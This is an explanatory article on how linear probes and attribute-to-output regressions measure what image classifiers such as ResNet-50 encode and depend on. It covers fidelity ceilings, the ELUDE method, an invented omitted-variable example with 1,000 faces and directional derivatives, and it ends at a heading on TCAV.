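# Linear probes for summarising how image classifiers depend on visual attributes

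## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the numbers inside a trained neural network, without changing the network, to learn whether those numbers carry information about some property of the input. Much of the work with probes concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "strawberry" or "fire engine". Training, rather than a programmer, sets a classifier's millions of numerical weights, and none of them is labelled. Researchers therefore have to measure how closely the classifier's output is associated with attributes, the visual properties that people can name and label in an image, such as colour, hair length or background. Linear models are the simplest way to relate attributes to what a network computes, but they are easy to over-interpret because a good score on one question can be mistaken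 for an answer to another.

### From pixels to a decision

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with about 25 million weights, takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels and processes it in layers. A convolutional layer has a set of small windows of weights. The network slides each window across the grid and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it at every position. One window may give a large sum where a dark patch meets a light one, and another may give a large sum where there is a lot of red. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative sums to zero. Some layers also shrink the grid by merging neighbouring positions. The next layer processes the resulting numbers in the same way. The numbers a layer computes for an image are called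 the image's features, or activations, at that layer.

By the last block of ResNet-50 the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the positions leaves one list of 2,048 features, $h$. The final layer turns this list into one score for each category $c$:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

For each category $c$, the classifier's final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The resulting score, $z_c$, is the category's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the classifier chooses the category with the highest logit.

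Everything before $h$ involves nonlinear steps, but the last step is a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain why this arrangement works. A linear classifier is the simplest useful kind, and training adjusts the earlier layers until their output suits it. The later layers put the information about the image into a more convenient form, but they cannot add to it, because of a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes of an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to recognise the lion and run.

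The last step is linear, so the logit is linear in $h$. But each entry of $h$ is a complicated function of the pixels, so the logit need not be linear in colour or hair length.

### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher collects images with a label for the attribute, runs them through the frozen network and records the features $h_i$ of each image $i$ at some chosen layer. If the attribute is a quantity $a_i$, say the share of the picture that is red, the usual method is least squares, which picks the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that make

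$$\sum_i (a_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2$$

as small as possible. The score is normally $R^2$, the share of the attribute's variance that the predictions account for, on images that played no part in the fit. With more features than images, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so practitioners often add a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ that keeps the weights small (ridge regression).

For a yes-or-no attribute the standard choice is logistic regression. It passes the weighted sum through a curve that runs from 0 to 1,

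$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

and picks the weights that minimise $-\sum_i [a_i \log p_i + (1 - a_i)\log(1 - p_i)]$, a sum that grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. Suppose a layer had only two features, and the weights for "red" came out as 1.5 and −1 with a constant of −1. An image with features 2 and 0.5 would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the curve turns into a probability of about 0.82. For an attribute with several values, such as ten colours, the probe has one row of weights per value and takes the form $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, the same form as the classifier's own last layer. The weights also pick out a direction in the space of features, which is the starting point for the method of concept activation vectors.

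Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recounts that language researchers had the idea of probing at about the same time. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the categories that the network learned to recognise, not attributes. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a probe on the input got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error fell to 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Classes become easier to separate with depth, with almost no reversals.

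Part of that fall needs discounting because the probes received different numbers of features. Alain and Bengio averaged each layer's features over positions to keep the probes small, which left three features for the probe on the input and 2,048 for the probe on the last block. But feature count doesn't explain the whole fall, because the error still drops by 26 points between the eighth and thirteenth blocks, which all supply 1,024 features. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a similar trend for the deeper ResNet-152, where probe accuracy on 300 classes peaks only at the very end.

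They also probed a small, untrained network with random weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the network's layers.

### Why linear

A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, should detect more information than a linear probe. The main argument against using one is that it may work out the attribute itself instead of detecting what the classifier already represents. For example, a probe as capable as the classifier could work out hair length from the raw pixels, so its success would show nothing about the classifier. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this as the worry that a larger probe may "learn the task", and adds that larger probes need more labelled examples, which for attributes usually means more hours of human labelling.

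Belinkov describes a test for this worry by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes of language models a control task with random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while nonlinear probes tended to have low selectivity.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts the advocates of minimal probes with Pimentel and colleagues, who want the most expressive probe available because a weak one underestimates the information present. They are right about the quantity of information, but no layer can contain more information than the pixels, so quantity is a poor guide to what the network has done with them. Another reason to prefer a linear probe at the final layer is that the classifier's own last step is a weighted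 sum, so whatever the probe can read there is at least in a form that step could use.

The choice between linear and nonlinear probes may matter less in practice than in theory. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes scored higher than linear ones but led to the same conclusions. Belinkov mentions earlier studies that found the same, but warns that rankings can reverse when they are based on selectivity instead of accuracy.

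Linear models also have coefficients that a person can read, with a qualification. A probe on 2,048 nameless features has 2,048 weights, and few of them mean anything singly. Readable coefficients come mostly from fitting in the other direction, from attributes to the classifier's output:

$$z_i \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_{i1} + \beta_2 a_{i2} + \dots$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for one category on image $i$, and $a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots$ are the image's labelled attributes. If $a_{i1}$ stands for red, $\beta_1$ is the difference in logit associated with red among images with the same other labelled attributes. This attribute-to-output model does not use the network's internal features, so a good fit means something different from a good fit of a probe.

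### Three questions about colour

We can ask three questions about how a classifier with a fire-engine category depends on colour. The first is whether colour is encoded, meaning that a probe can read it from the features. The second is whether the fire-engine logit rises and falls with redness over a collection of pictures. The third is whether the logit for a given picture would change if only the engine's colour changed.

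A linear probe tests whether the network encodes an attribute such as colour, and an attribute-to-output model tests whether the output varies with that attribute. Only changing the image or the network can test whether repainting a vehicle would change the output. These tests can give different answers. The network may encode colour without using it in the decision. The logit may also vary with redness only because the red vehicles in the collection are the ones with ladders, and the network responds to ladders. The ladder is then a confounder, a property that is correlated with the attribute under study and may produce the effect credited to that attribute.

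Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021), in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, give a clear example of encoding. They collected 100 clothing images for each of ten colours and another 100 for each of ten textures, ran them through an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and tried to recover the labels from five successive blocks. They gave each image the most common label among its five nearest neighbours in feature space. This differs from a linear probe but tests much the same thing, which is whether images that share an attribute lie together.

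| Block of ResNet-50 | Colour accuracy | Texture accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 78.4% | 92.5% |

Guessing would score 10%. Colour is easiest to read from the early layers and gets harder to read towards the output, unlike the object categories that Alain and Bengio probed, which the last layers are trained to separate. Baloian and colleagues did not examine how the network's ImageNet logits varied with the colour of the clothes, or recolour any garment to see whether its classification changed, so their experiment cannot show that the network "uses" colour in block 2 and texture in block 4.

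A linear probe can decode an attribute that a network doesn't use, as experiments on untrained networks show. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of shapes in various textures and colours and fitted linear probes to AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and ResNet-50 before training. The probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and from ResNet-50, although the networks had random weights and had not learned to use colour for any decision. After the networks were trained to classify by one attribute, probe accuracy for the irrelevant attributes fell but stayed above chance.

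Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, with enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, a linear probe could already read two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network about 100 features wide. They then fitted the regression in reverse, predicting the features from the variables, and at larger widths it explained only about a fifth of the features' variance. So a probe can read an attribute almost perfectly even when that attribute accounts for only a small part of the variation inside the network.

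Trained networks show the same gap between what a probe can read and what determines the network's output. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A linear probe on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape correctly in 77.9% of them, while AlexNet's own output matched the shape in 19.3% and the texture in 32.1%. The probe had a slight advantage because it was trained on these composite images and AlexNet on ordinary photographs, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 60 points on its own.

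Researchers disagree about whether such networks favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the composites spread texture over the whole background and mix colour and local shape into it. When they instead removed one kind of cue at a time from ordinary photographs, they found ResNet-50 far more sensitive to the loss of local shape than to the loss of texture. The disagreement is about which attributes the network depends on, so a probe could not have settled it.

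A probe can even predict an object's usual colour from a picture that has no colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) fitted linear probes to predict this colour, such as yellow for a banana, from greyscale pictures. With the largest DINOv2 model, which is a vision transformer and not a convolutional network, the probe was right for 51.8% of objects, compared with 80.6% for colour pictures and about 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The features still carried information about the kind of object in the picture, which is correlated with colour.

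### What "aggregate" means

Removing colour from the picture comes closer to testing the effect of repainting, but the result depends on the images used, so any answer must specify them. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 kept 92.4% of its accuracy when they converted 800 photographs to greyscale. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a baseline ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.5% on greyscale input, so it kept about 85%. Burgert and colleagues' test was easier because they mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified with the most confidence, and they scored 16 broad categories, where losing colour is less likely to change the answer.

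The effect of removing colour varies more between kinds of image. In the same study, most networks trained on medical images lost a substantial part of their accuracy without colour. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) found that greyscale hurt networks trained on bird species much more than networks trained on cat and dog breeds, and that the pattern across datasets was similar for four architectures. Each dataset had its own trained network, so these comparisons mix the effect of the images with the effect of the training.

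Aggregate dependence is how much the classifier's output changes with an attribute on average over a stated set of images. For the effect of changing the attribute alone, with $n$ images, one can write it as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ z(x_i \text{ with the attribute}) - z(x_i \text{ without it}) \right]$$

where $z$ is the logit of interest and the two versions of image $x_i$ differ in nothing else. An attribute-to-output model estimates an average too, but from differences between images, so confounders can enter it. The set over which researchers fit and score such a model is the audit set: images held out from the classifier's training, with labels for the attributes.

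An attribute's average effect can be small because the attribute hardly matters or because its effects cancel. If red raises the logit by 2 on half of the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though colour changes the output on every image. Accuracy can also hide effects, since a logit can change a lot without changing the predicted class.

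## Predicting the classifier's output from labelled attributes

The simplest way to estimate aggregate dependence is to use the audit set to fit a model that predicts the classifier's output from visual attributes. A researcher chooses which output to explain, labels the attributes, fits a linear model that keeps only some of them, and measures how much of the output the model reproduces on images not used in the fit. The result depends heavily on the researcher's choices at each step.

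### Choosing the output

If the target is a logit, each coefficient is in logit units. Logits suit a linear model because the classifier's last layer computes them as weighted sums. But a single logit does not determine the classification, because adding 5 to every category's logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. An attribute could therefore go with higher logits in every category and have no bearing on which one the classifier picks. It is safer to explain the difference between two logits, such as fire engine minus ambulance. This difference equals $\log(p_{\text{fire engine}} / p_{\text{ambulance}})$ and does not depend on the other categories' logits.

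Probabilities are easier to understand than logits but fit a linear model less well. In a classifier with two categories, let $z$ be the difference between their logits, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ from 1 to 4 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.98. Raising it by another 3, from 4 to 7, adds less than 0.02. An attribute that raises $z$ by 3 will therefore get a small coefficient on the probability scale if the classifier is already confident about most images in the audit set.

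A third possible target is the predicted category, which is all that most users of a classifier see. The linear model is then a logistic regression, and a coefficient is the change in the log-odds that the classifier predicts the category. This target discards the margin, so a category that leads by 0.01 logits is treated the same as one that leads by 10.

Researchers can also regress the classifier's errors on attributes, which requires the true categories. The coefficients then describe where the classifier fails, which can differ greatly from what its output depends on. Suppose a classifier treats long hair as evidence that a face is a woman's. It will make more mistakes on long-haired men and fewer on long-haired women. If these effects cancelled out across the dataset, long hair would have a coefficient near zero in the error model, even though the output depends strongly on it.

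*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of target can matter. It explains a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. Fitting labelled attributes to the network's scores for all the categories gave bed, building (with a negative sign) and pillow the largest coefficients for "bedroom". Fitting them to the predicted category alone gave cap, buffet and saucepan the largest. The paper also compares six versions of the explanation that differ in the target, the coding of the attributes, or both. For a given category, the top ten attributes of two versions had a median of one in common, or two when the network only had to separate indoor from outdoor scenes.

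### Labelling the attributes

Each image in the audit set needs a value for each attribute, usually 1 for present and 0 for absent. Few image collections have such labels, so researchers often use whichever one is available. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested the effect of this choice by fitting the same kind of model to the same Places365 network on two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. On ADE20k, the most important attributes for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight. On Pascal, they were tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. Because the network was the same, the difference comes entirely from the images and their labels. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

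They recommend an audit set that resembles the classifier's training data. If the purpose is to judge a classifier in use, the audit set should also resemble the images it is used on, because aggregate dependence is an average over a specified set of images.

A researcher can save labour by having a model score the attributes instead of having people label them. In the UFO experiments, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations based on continuous scores, computed from the network's own features, matched the network's output more closely than explanations based on human labels. For the 365-way classifier, the average distance between the explanation's scores and the network's was 4.12 with human labels and 2.20 with continuous scores. They caution that such scores may contain other information, including attributes that nobody has labelled. Human labels have a clearer meaning, because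 a computed score for "bed" can also reflect anything in the features that goes with beds. Part of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with beds.

The number of attributes also has a practical limit. In their work on audit sets, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 100 people to mark which attributes on a list appeared in a picture. With 8 attributes on the list, people found 72% of those present, and with 32 they found 57%. When asked about the ideal length of an explanation, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 attributes and only 6% chose 64.

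### Fitting a sparse model

To keep the list short, researchers usually add an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each coefficient. For a logit $z_i$ and attributes $a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots$, the model minimises

$$\sum_i \Big(z_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j a_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Ridge regression penalises the square of each coefficient, so the penalty on a small coefficient is negligible and few coefficients reach exactly zero. The L1 penalty is proportional to the coefficient's absolute value, so shrinking a small coefficient reduces the penalty as much as shrinking a large one by the same amount. If the attributes are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the L1 penalty moves each coefficient from its unpenalised value $b$ towards zero by a fixed amount $t$, which grows with $\lambda$, and sets it to zero if $|b| \le t$. With $t = 0.5$, a coefficient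 of 2 becomes 1.5 and a coefficient of 0.3 becomes 0.

The penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so they are too small, and a zero means only that the attribute did not improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. When two attributes are strongly correlated, the penalty may keep one and drop the other because of a few images. A common remedy for the shrinkage is to use the penalty only to select attributes and then refit the model without it, but this does not restore an attribute that the penalty wrongly dropped.

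### Fidelity and its ceiling

When the target is a logit, the usual measure of fidelity is $R^2$, computed on held-out images with the classifier's own output in place of the truth:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{z}_i - z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Here $\hat{z}_i$ is the linear model's prediction and $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. *When stakes are high* (2020) applies the same formula to simple models that imitate gradient-boosted models, and reports an average of 90% over six datasets. Image classifiers are harder to imitate this way because an attribute-to-output model gets a few dozen labels in place of 150,000 pixel values, whereas a model that imitates a tabular one can use the same input columns.

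Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful summary has to reproduce the classifier's mistakes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found linear models that closely matched a neural network's output but predicted the data no better than linear models trained directly on it, and in several cases worse. Even if a linear summary misses only a small part of the output, that part can be what makes the network useful.

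High fidelity also does not show that the summary and the classifier rely on the same things. *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to imitate an AI grader's scores for physics graphs. The two models' agreement was limited, but the paper notes that even close agreement would not have shown that they used the same image features.

When the target is the predicted category, fidelity is the share of held-out images on which the linear model and the classifier choose the same one. This share needs a floor and a ceiling to be interpretable. Guessing at random gives 50% agreement with a two-way classifier and about 6% with a 16-way classifier. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, handle a similar problem by rescaling. Their completeness score takes the accuracy that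 a network can reach from a set of concepts alone, subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, and divides by the network's full accuracy minus the same amount. The equivalent for fidelity $F$ is

$$\frac{F - F_{\text{floor}}}{F_{\text{ceiling}} - F_{\text{floor}}}$$

To estimate the ceiling, Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one trained on the audit images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer used all of the network's final features, but it matched the original 365-way classifier on only 75.7% of the ADE20k images and 63.7% of the Pascal images. For a bird classifier, whose audit images were much like its training images, the figure was 89.3%.

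This is better treated as a benchmark than as the strict upper bound they call it. The network's original last layer is also a linear model on those features, and it reproduces the network's predictions perfectly. The new layer falls short because it must learn 365 categories from about 12,000 ADE20k images, or roughly 32 per category, and those images are unlike the network's training images. An attribute-to-output model has far fewer weights to learn, so it could in principle do better than the new layer. The benchmark is still useful because it shows how much of the shortfall would probably remain if the attributes were perfect.

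### ELUDE

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, carried out the whole procedure and added a second stage to describe what the attributes miss. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the category that the classifier predicts for image $x_i$, $A(x_i)$ the list of zeros and ones for its labelled attributes, and $f(x_i)$ its features at the network's second-to-last layer. The first stage fits attributes to predictions with an L1 penalty:

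$$\min_{W_A} \sum_i \text{CE}\big(\hat{y}_i,\; W_A^\top A(x_i)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert W_A \rVert_1$$

The cross-entropy, CE, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the linear model gives to the category $\hat{y}_i$. The second stage freezes $W_A$ and adds a contribution from the network's features:

$$\min_{U, V} \sum_i \text{CE}\big(\hat{y}_i,\; W_A^\top A(x_i) + (U^\top V)^\top f(x_i)\big)$$

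The matrix $U$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank of the remainder, so it condenses the features into $r$ numbers. The matrix $V$ turns these numbers into contributions to each category. The order of the stages is essential because, if both parts were fitted together, the feature part could copy the network's last layer, and none of the output would be credited to the attributes.

For the scene classifiers, the audit set was ADE20k, with 11,839 images for fitting, 3,947 for tuning and 3,947 for testing. The attributes were the 112 objects and parts that appear in at least 150 of the fitting images. The penalty was set by plotting the share of predictions reproduced against the number of attributes kept and choosing the point where the curve levelled off.

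| Classifier | Attributes alone | Ceiling | With the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | 97.7% | not needed |
| Scenes, 16 categories | 46.2% | 78.0% | over 75% (rank 8) |
| Birds, 200 species, attribute-based network | 29.4% | 89.3% | over 80% (rank 8) |

The indoor/outdoor model kept six attributes. Sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) counted towards outdoors, and floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) towards indoors. The model predicts the classifier's output nearly as accurately as possible, and its coefficients agree with common sense. They don't establish that the network detects sky, however, because a network that responded to bright daylight would produce much the same predictions, and therefore similar coefficients.

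With 16 categories, the linear model kept 29 attributes and reproduced fewer than half of the network's predictions. It recovered 99.0% of the "home/hotel" predictions and 93.5% of the "commercial buildings/towns" predictions, but none in seven categories. The average over categories is only 21%. The overall figure is higher because categories with more images count for more, and ADE20k has many pictures of homes.

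Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated the rank needed for the remainder by finding the smallest rank at which features alone could imitate the classifier, which was 32, and subtracting the 29 attributes already in use. This suggested a rank of about 3, but fidelity passed 70% only at rank 4 and 75% only at rank 8. They suggest that the 29 attributes did not cover all 16 categories, so the remainder had to account for more. The rule is also unreliable because a linear map onto 16 scores cannot have a rank above 16. The figure of 32 therefore probably reflects how well the training went more than the number of directions the classifier needs.

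The remainder's directions are unlabelled, but one can look at the images that score highest on each. At rank 4, the top images for one direction showed castle-like buildings, and at rank 8, those for others showed shop windows and golf courses. These are candidates for new labels. As a further check, the team made heat maps of the regions that mattered to the original network and to the remainder. The remainder's maps had an average overlap of 6.5% with the labelled objects, compared with 8.8% for the original network's maps.

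The remainder also contains information about the attributes, because the network's features encode many of them and the second stage can use this information, for example to undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) describes an unconstrained remainder of this kind as prone to leaks, and instead models the correlations between the labelled and unlabelled parts explicitly.

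Prediction accuracy alone doesn't determine how to divide credit between labelled and unlabelled parts. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) trained networks to predict from labelled attributes together with an unlabelled side channel. Two of these networks classified celebrities' faces as young or not, with accuracies of 84.9% and 84.8%. The first gave many of its largest weights to the side channel. The second, which was penalised in training for relying on the side channel, gave its largest weights to labelled attributes such as grey hair. ELUDE resolves the ambiguity by fitting the labelled attributes first, so its figures for attributes alone favour them.

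The bird results are the most surprising because one of the networks, a concept bottleneck model, was built to classify by attributes. It has an intermediate layer trained to predict 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and throat colour, and it predicts the species from that layer. Yet the true labels for the same 112 attributes reproduced only 29.4% of its predictions, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same birds. For each species, Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the ten attributes with the largest coefficients in their model with the top ten in the network's own last layer. On average, only two appeared in both lists. Their explanation is that the intermediate layer outputs continuous values that carry more information than the attributes they are named after. The network's designers had found that its accuracy dropped sharply when they pushed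 those values towards 0 and 1. The attribute training did make some difference, since the ordinary ResNet-18 needed a remainder of rank 32 to pass 80%, compared with rank 8 for the bottleneck model.

For the full 365-way scene classifier, they used 660 attributes, the same set as Interpretable Basis Decomposition, an earlier method that works with directions inside the network. The classifier predicted 121 scenes more than 25 times each. The attributes reproduced none of its predictions for 46 of these scenes, including berth and arcade, and more than 80% for only eight, including bedroom, kitchen, street and skyscraper. Adding a remainder of rank 64 raised overall fidelity to just over 70%.

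Newer methods avoid hand labelling. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, had a language model propose 25 visual concepts for each category and used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to locate them in the images. They found directions in the classifier's features that correspond to these concepts and rebuilt the features from those directions. For a ResNet-50 on 364 Places365 categories, the rebuilt features gave the same prediction as the originals almost every time. This result is not comparable with ELUDE's 46.2%, because the method estimates the strength of each concept in a new image from the classifier's own features. The estimate for "maple neck" can therefore include information unrelated to the neck of a guitar.

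### Why fidelity falls as categories multiply

Agreement falls from 95.7% to 46.2% partly because random guessing agrees with a two-way classifier far more often than with a 16-way one, and partly because the ceiling is lower for the 16-way classifier. Rescaling each figure so that random guessing scores 0% and the ceiling scores 100% gives 96% and 56%, a smaller but still large gap.

The main reason is that two images with the same labels must get the same prediction from any attribute-to-output model. Suppose that the labels for two photographs are both sky, tree and building, but one shows a castle and the other a block of flats. An indoor/outdoor classifier puts both outdoors, and the attributes can reproduce that. A 16-way classifier may call one "cultural/historical" and the other "commercial buildings/towns", and then the linear model must get at least one of them wrong. If $P(a)$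 is the share of images with the pattern of labels $a$, the best fidelity that any model of the attributes can reach is

$$\sum_a P(a) \max_c P(c \mid a)$$

where $P(c \mid a)$ is the share of those images that the classifier puts in category $c$. Dividing a category into finer ones can never raise the largest share within a pattern, and usually lowers it. So with a fixed set of attributes, this limit can only fall or stay the same as the categories get finer. The limit holds for nonlinear models as well, so a more flexible model cannot get round it. Finer attributes can.

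Scarce data adds to the problem. The bird audit used 60% of its 5,794 images for fitting, or about 17 per species. The model had to estimate up to 112 coefficients for each species from those few positive examples, so the L1 penalty removes many attributes that would help.

A partial solution is to explain a smaller part of the classifier's behaviour at a time. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates how a linear model can closely approximate a small section of a complicated decision boundary even when it cannot approximate the whole. For example, one could fit a separate model to the photographs of homes to find which attributes distinguish the images classified as bedrooms from those classified as living rooms. That model's coefficients would apply only to homes.

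### An invented example with 1,000 faces

Low fidelity is also a problem because any unlabelled property that affects the output can distort the coefficients of the labelled attributes. An invented example makes the size of the distortion easy to calculate.

Suppose an audit set contains 1,000 faces. Of these, 200 are blond, and 160 of the blond faces have long hair. The other 800 are not blond, and 320 of them have long hair. For some category, the classifier's logit is

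$$z = 1 + 3 \times \text{long hair} + \text{noise}$$

where long hair is 1 or 0. The noise stands for everything else in the picture; it has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to hair length and colour. Colour does not appear in the formula, so dyeing the hair would not change the logit.

| | Long hair | Short hair | Average logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 160 faces, average logit 4 | 40 faces, average logit 1 | 3.4 |
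| Not blond | 320 faces, average logit 4 | 480 faces, average logit 1 | 2.2 |

A researcher who has labels for colour alone will find a slope of 3.4 − 2.2 = 1.2, but it would be wrong to report that blond hair raises the logit by 1.2. Collecting more faces would only make this wrong answer more precise. With 1,000 faces, the slope is already almost nine standard errors from zero.

When both attributes are labelled, the regression compares faces of the same hair length. Within each column of the table, blond and other faces have the same average logit, so the coefficient is 0 for colour and 3 for long hair.

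The $R^2$ values follow from the variances. Long hair occurs in 48% of the faces, so it contributes $3^2 \times 0.48 \times 0.52 = 2.25$ to the variance of the logit. The noise contributes 1, so the total is 3.25. The regression on both attributes accounts for 2.25, so its $R^2$ is $2.25/3.25 = 0.69$. The regression on colour alone accounts for $1.2^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.23$, so its $R^2$ is 0.07. Dividing the 0.69 between correlated attributes is a separate problem.

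The 1.2 is a case of omitted-variable bias, for which there is a general formula. Suppose the output depends on a labelled attribute $x$ and an unlabelled attribute $v$:

$$z = a + bx + cv + u$$

Suppose also that $v$ tends to vary with $x$, as $v = d + fx + e$, where $u$ and $e$ are unrelated to $x$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$z = (a + cd) + (b + cf)x + (u + ce)$$

A regression on $x$ alone therefore estimates $b + cf$ instead of $b$. In the example, $x$ is blond hair and $v$ is long hair. The true effect of colour is $b = 0$, and the effect of long hair is $c = 3$. Long hair occurs in 80% of blond faces and 40% of the others, so $f = 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. The slope is $0 + 3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$.

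The bias disappears only if the missing attribute has no effect on the output ($c = 0$) or does not vary with the labelled one ($f = 0$). Its sign depends on both $c$ and $f$. If long hair lowered the logit by 3, blond hair would appear to lower it by 1.2.

In this example, the low $R^2$ of 0.07 at least hints that something is missing, but a stronger correlation between hair colour and length would remove that hint. Suppose 95% of the blond faces and 5% of the others had long hair, with the same formula for the logit. Colour alone would then have a slope of 2.7 and an $R^2$ of 0.45, compared with a maximum of 0.61 for both attributes together. The summary would look fairly faithful even though colour still had no effect on the classifier.

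Having a label for hair length is not enough if the label is unreliable. Suppose the annotators of the original 1,000 faces get hair length wrong on one face in ten, at random. Regressing on both attributes now gives coefficients of 2.30 for long hair and 0.46 for blond. Because colour is correlated with true hair length, it picks up part of what the faulty label misses. Regression on manipulated faces, with colour changed independently of hair length, avoids both problems by making $f$ zero.

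## Measuring how the output responds to an attribute's direction in the network

An attribute-to-output model compares different images, which differ in more than the listed attributes. A second procedure works on one image at a time. The researcher picks a layer, finds the direction in its feature space that corresponds to the attribute, and measures how the class logit changes when each image's features shift slightly in that direction.

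Let $h$ be an image's features at the chosen layer, and let $g_k(h)$ be the logit for category $k$ that the later layers compute from them. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the response of the logit is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h + \varepsilon v) - g_k(h)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_k(h) \cdot v$$

The gradient, $\nabla g_k(h)$, lists how fast the logit changes with each feature. This step compares each image only with itself, so differences between images don't affect it, but they do affect the choice of $v$, because researchers find that direction by comparing images with and without the attribute.

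### Choosing the layer

The procedure only makes sense at a layer that encodes the attribute, and the best layer for reading an attribute is often not the last. Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, using 140,000 photographs of the retina from 68,000 people. They trained 93 copies of Inception-v3, a convolutional network, each to predict a different variable, such as age, height or blood pressure. They then fitted linear probes for all 93 variables at 19 layers of every network, for a total of 164,331 probes. Probe performance usually rose up to the middle layers and fell towards the output, but it levelled off or kept rising when the probe predicted the variable that the network was trained to predict.

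How well a probe worked depended more on the variable than on the network. Probes for age, and for whether the picture showed a left or a right eye, worked well on almost any of the networks. Probes predicted height poorly from every network, with an $R^2$ that never exceeded 0.3, and did better on networks trained to predict blood testosterone or sex than on the network trained to predict height. As with the untrained networks, a good probe score may depend more on the pictures than on anything the network learned.

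As a baseline, Blumer and colleagues predicted each variable from the network's output alone, which is a single number. This usually did much worse than the probes. In a few cases, such as blood pressure in the network trained to predict age, it did about as well, so the probe may have succeeded only because blood pressure correlates with age.

In a linear regression with one predictor, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation between the two variables, whichever is the predictor. For a continuous variable, the baseline's $R^2$ is therefore also the fidelity of an attribute-to-output model with that one attribute, apart from sampling error. If the probe predicts a variable well but the baseline predicts it poorly, the layer encodes the variable but the output hardly varies with it, at least linearly.

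### TCAV and the share of positive responses

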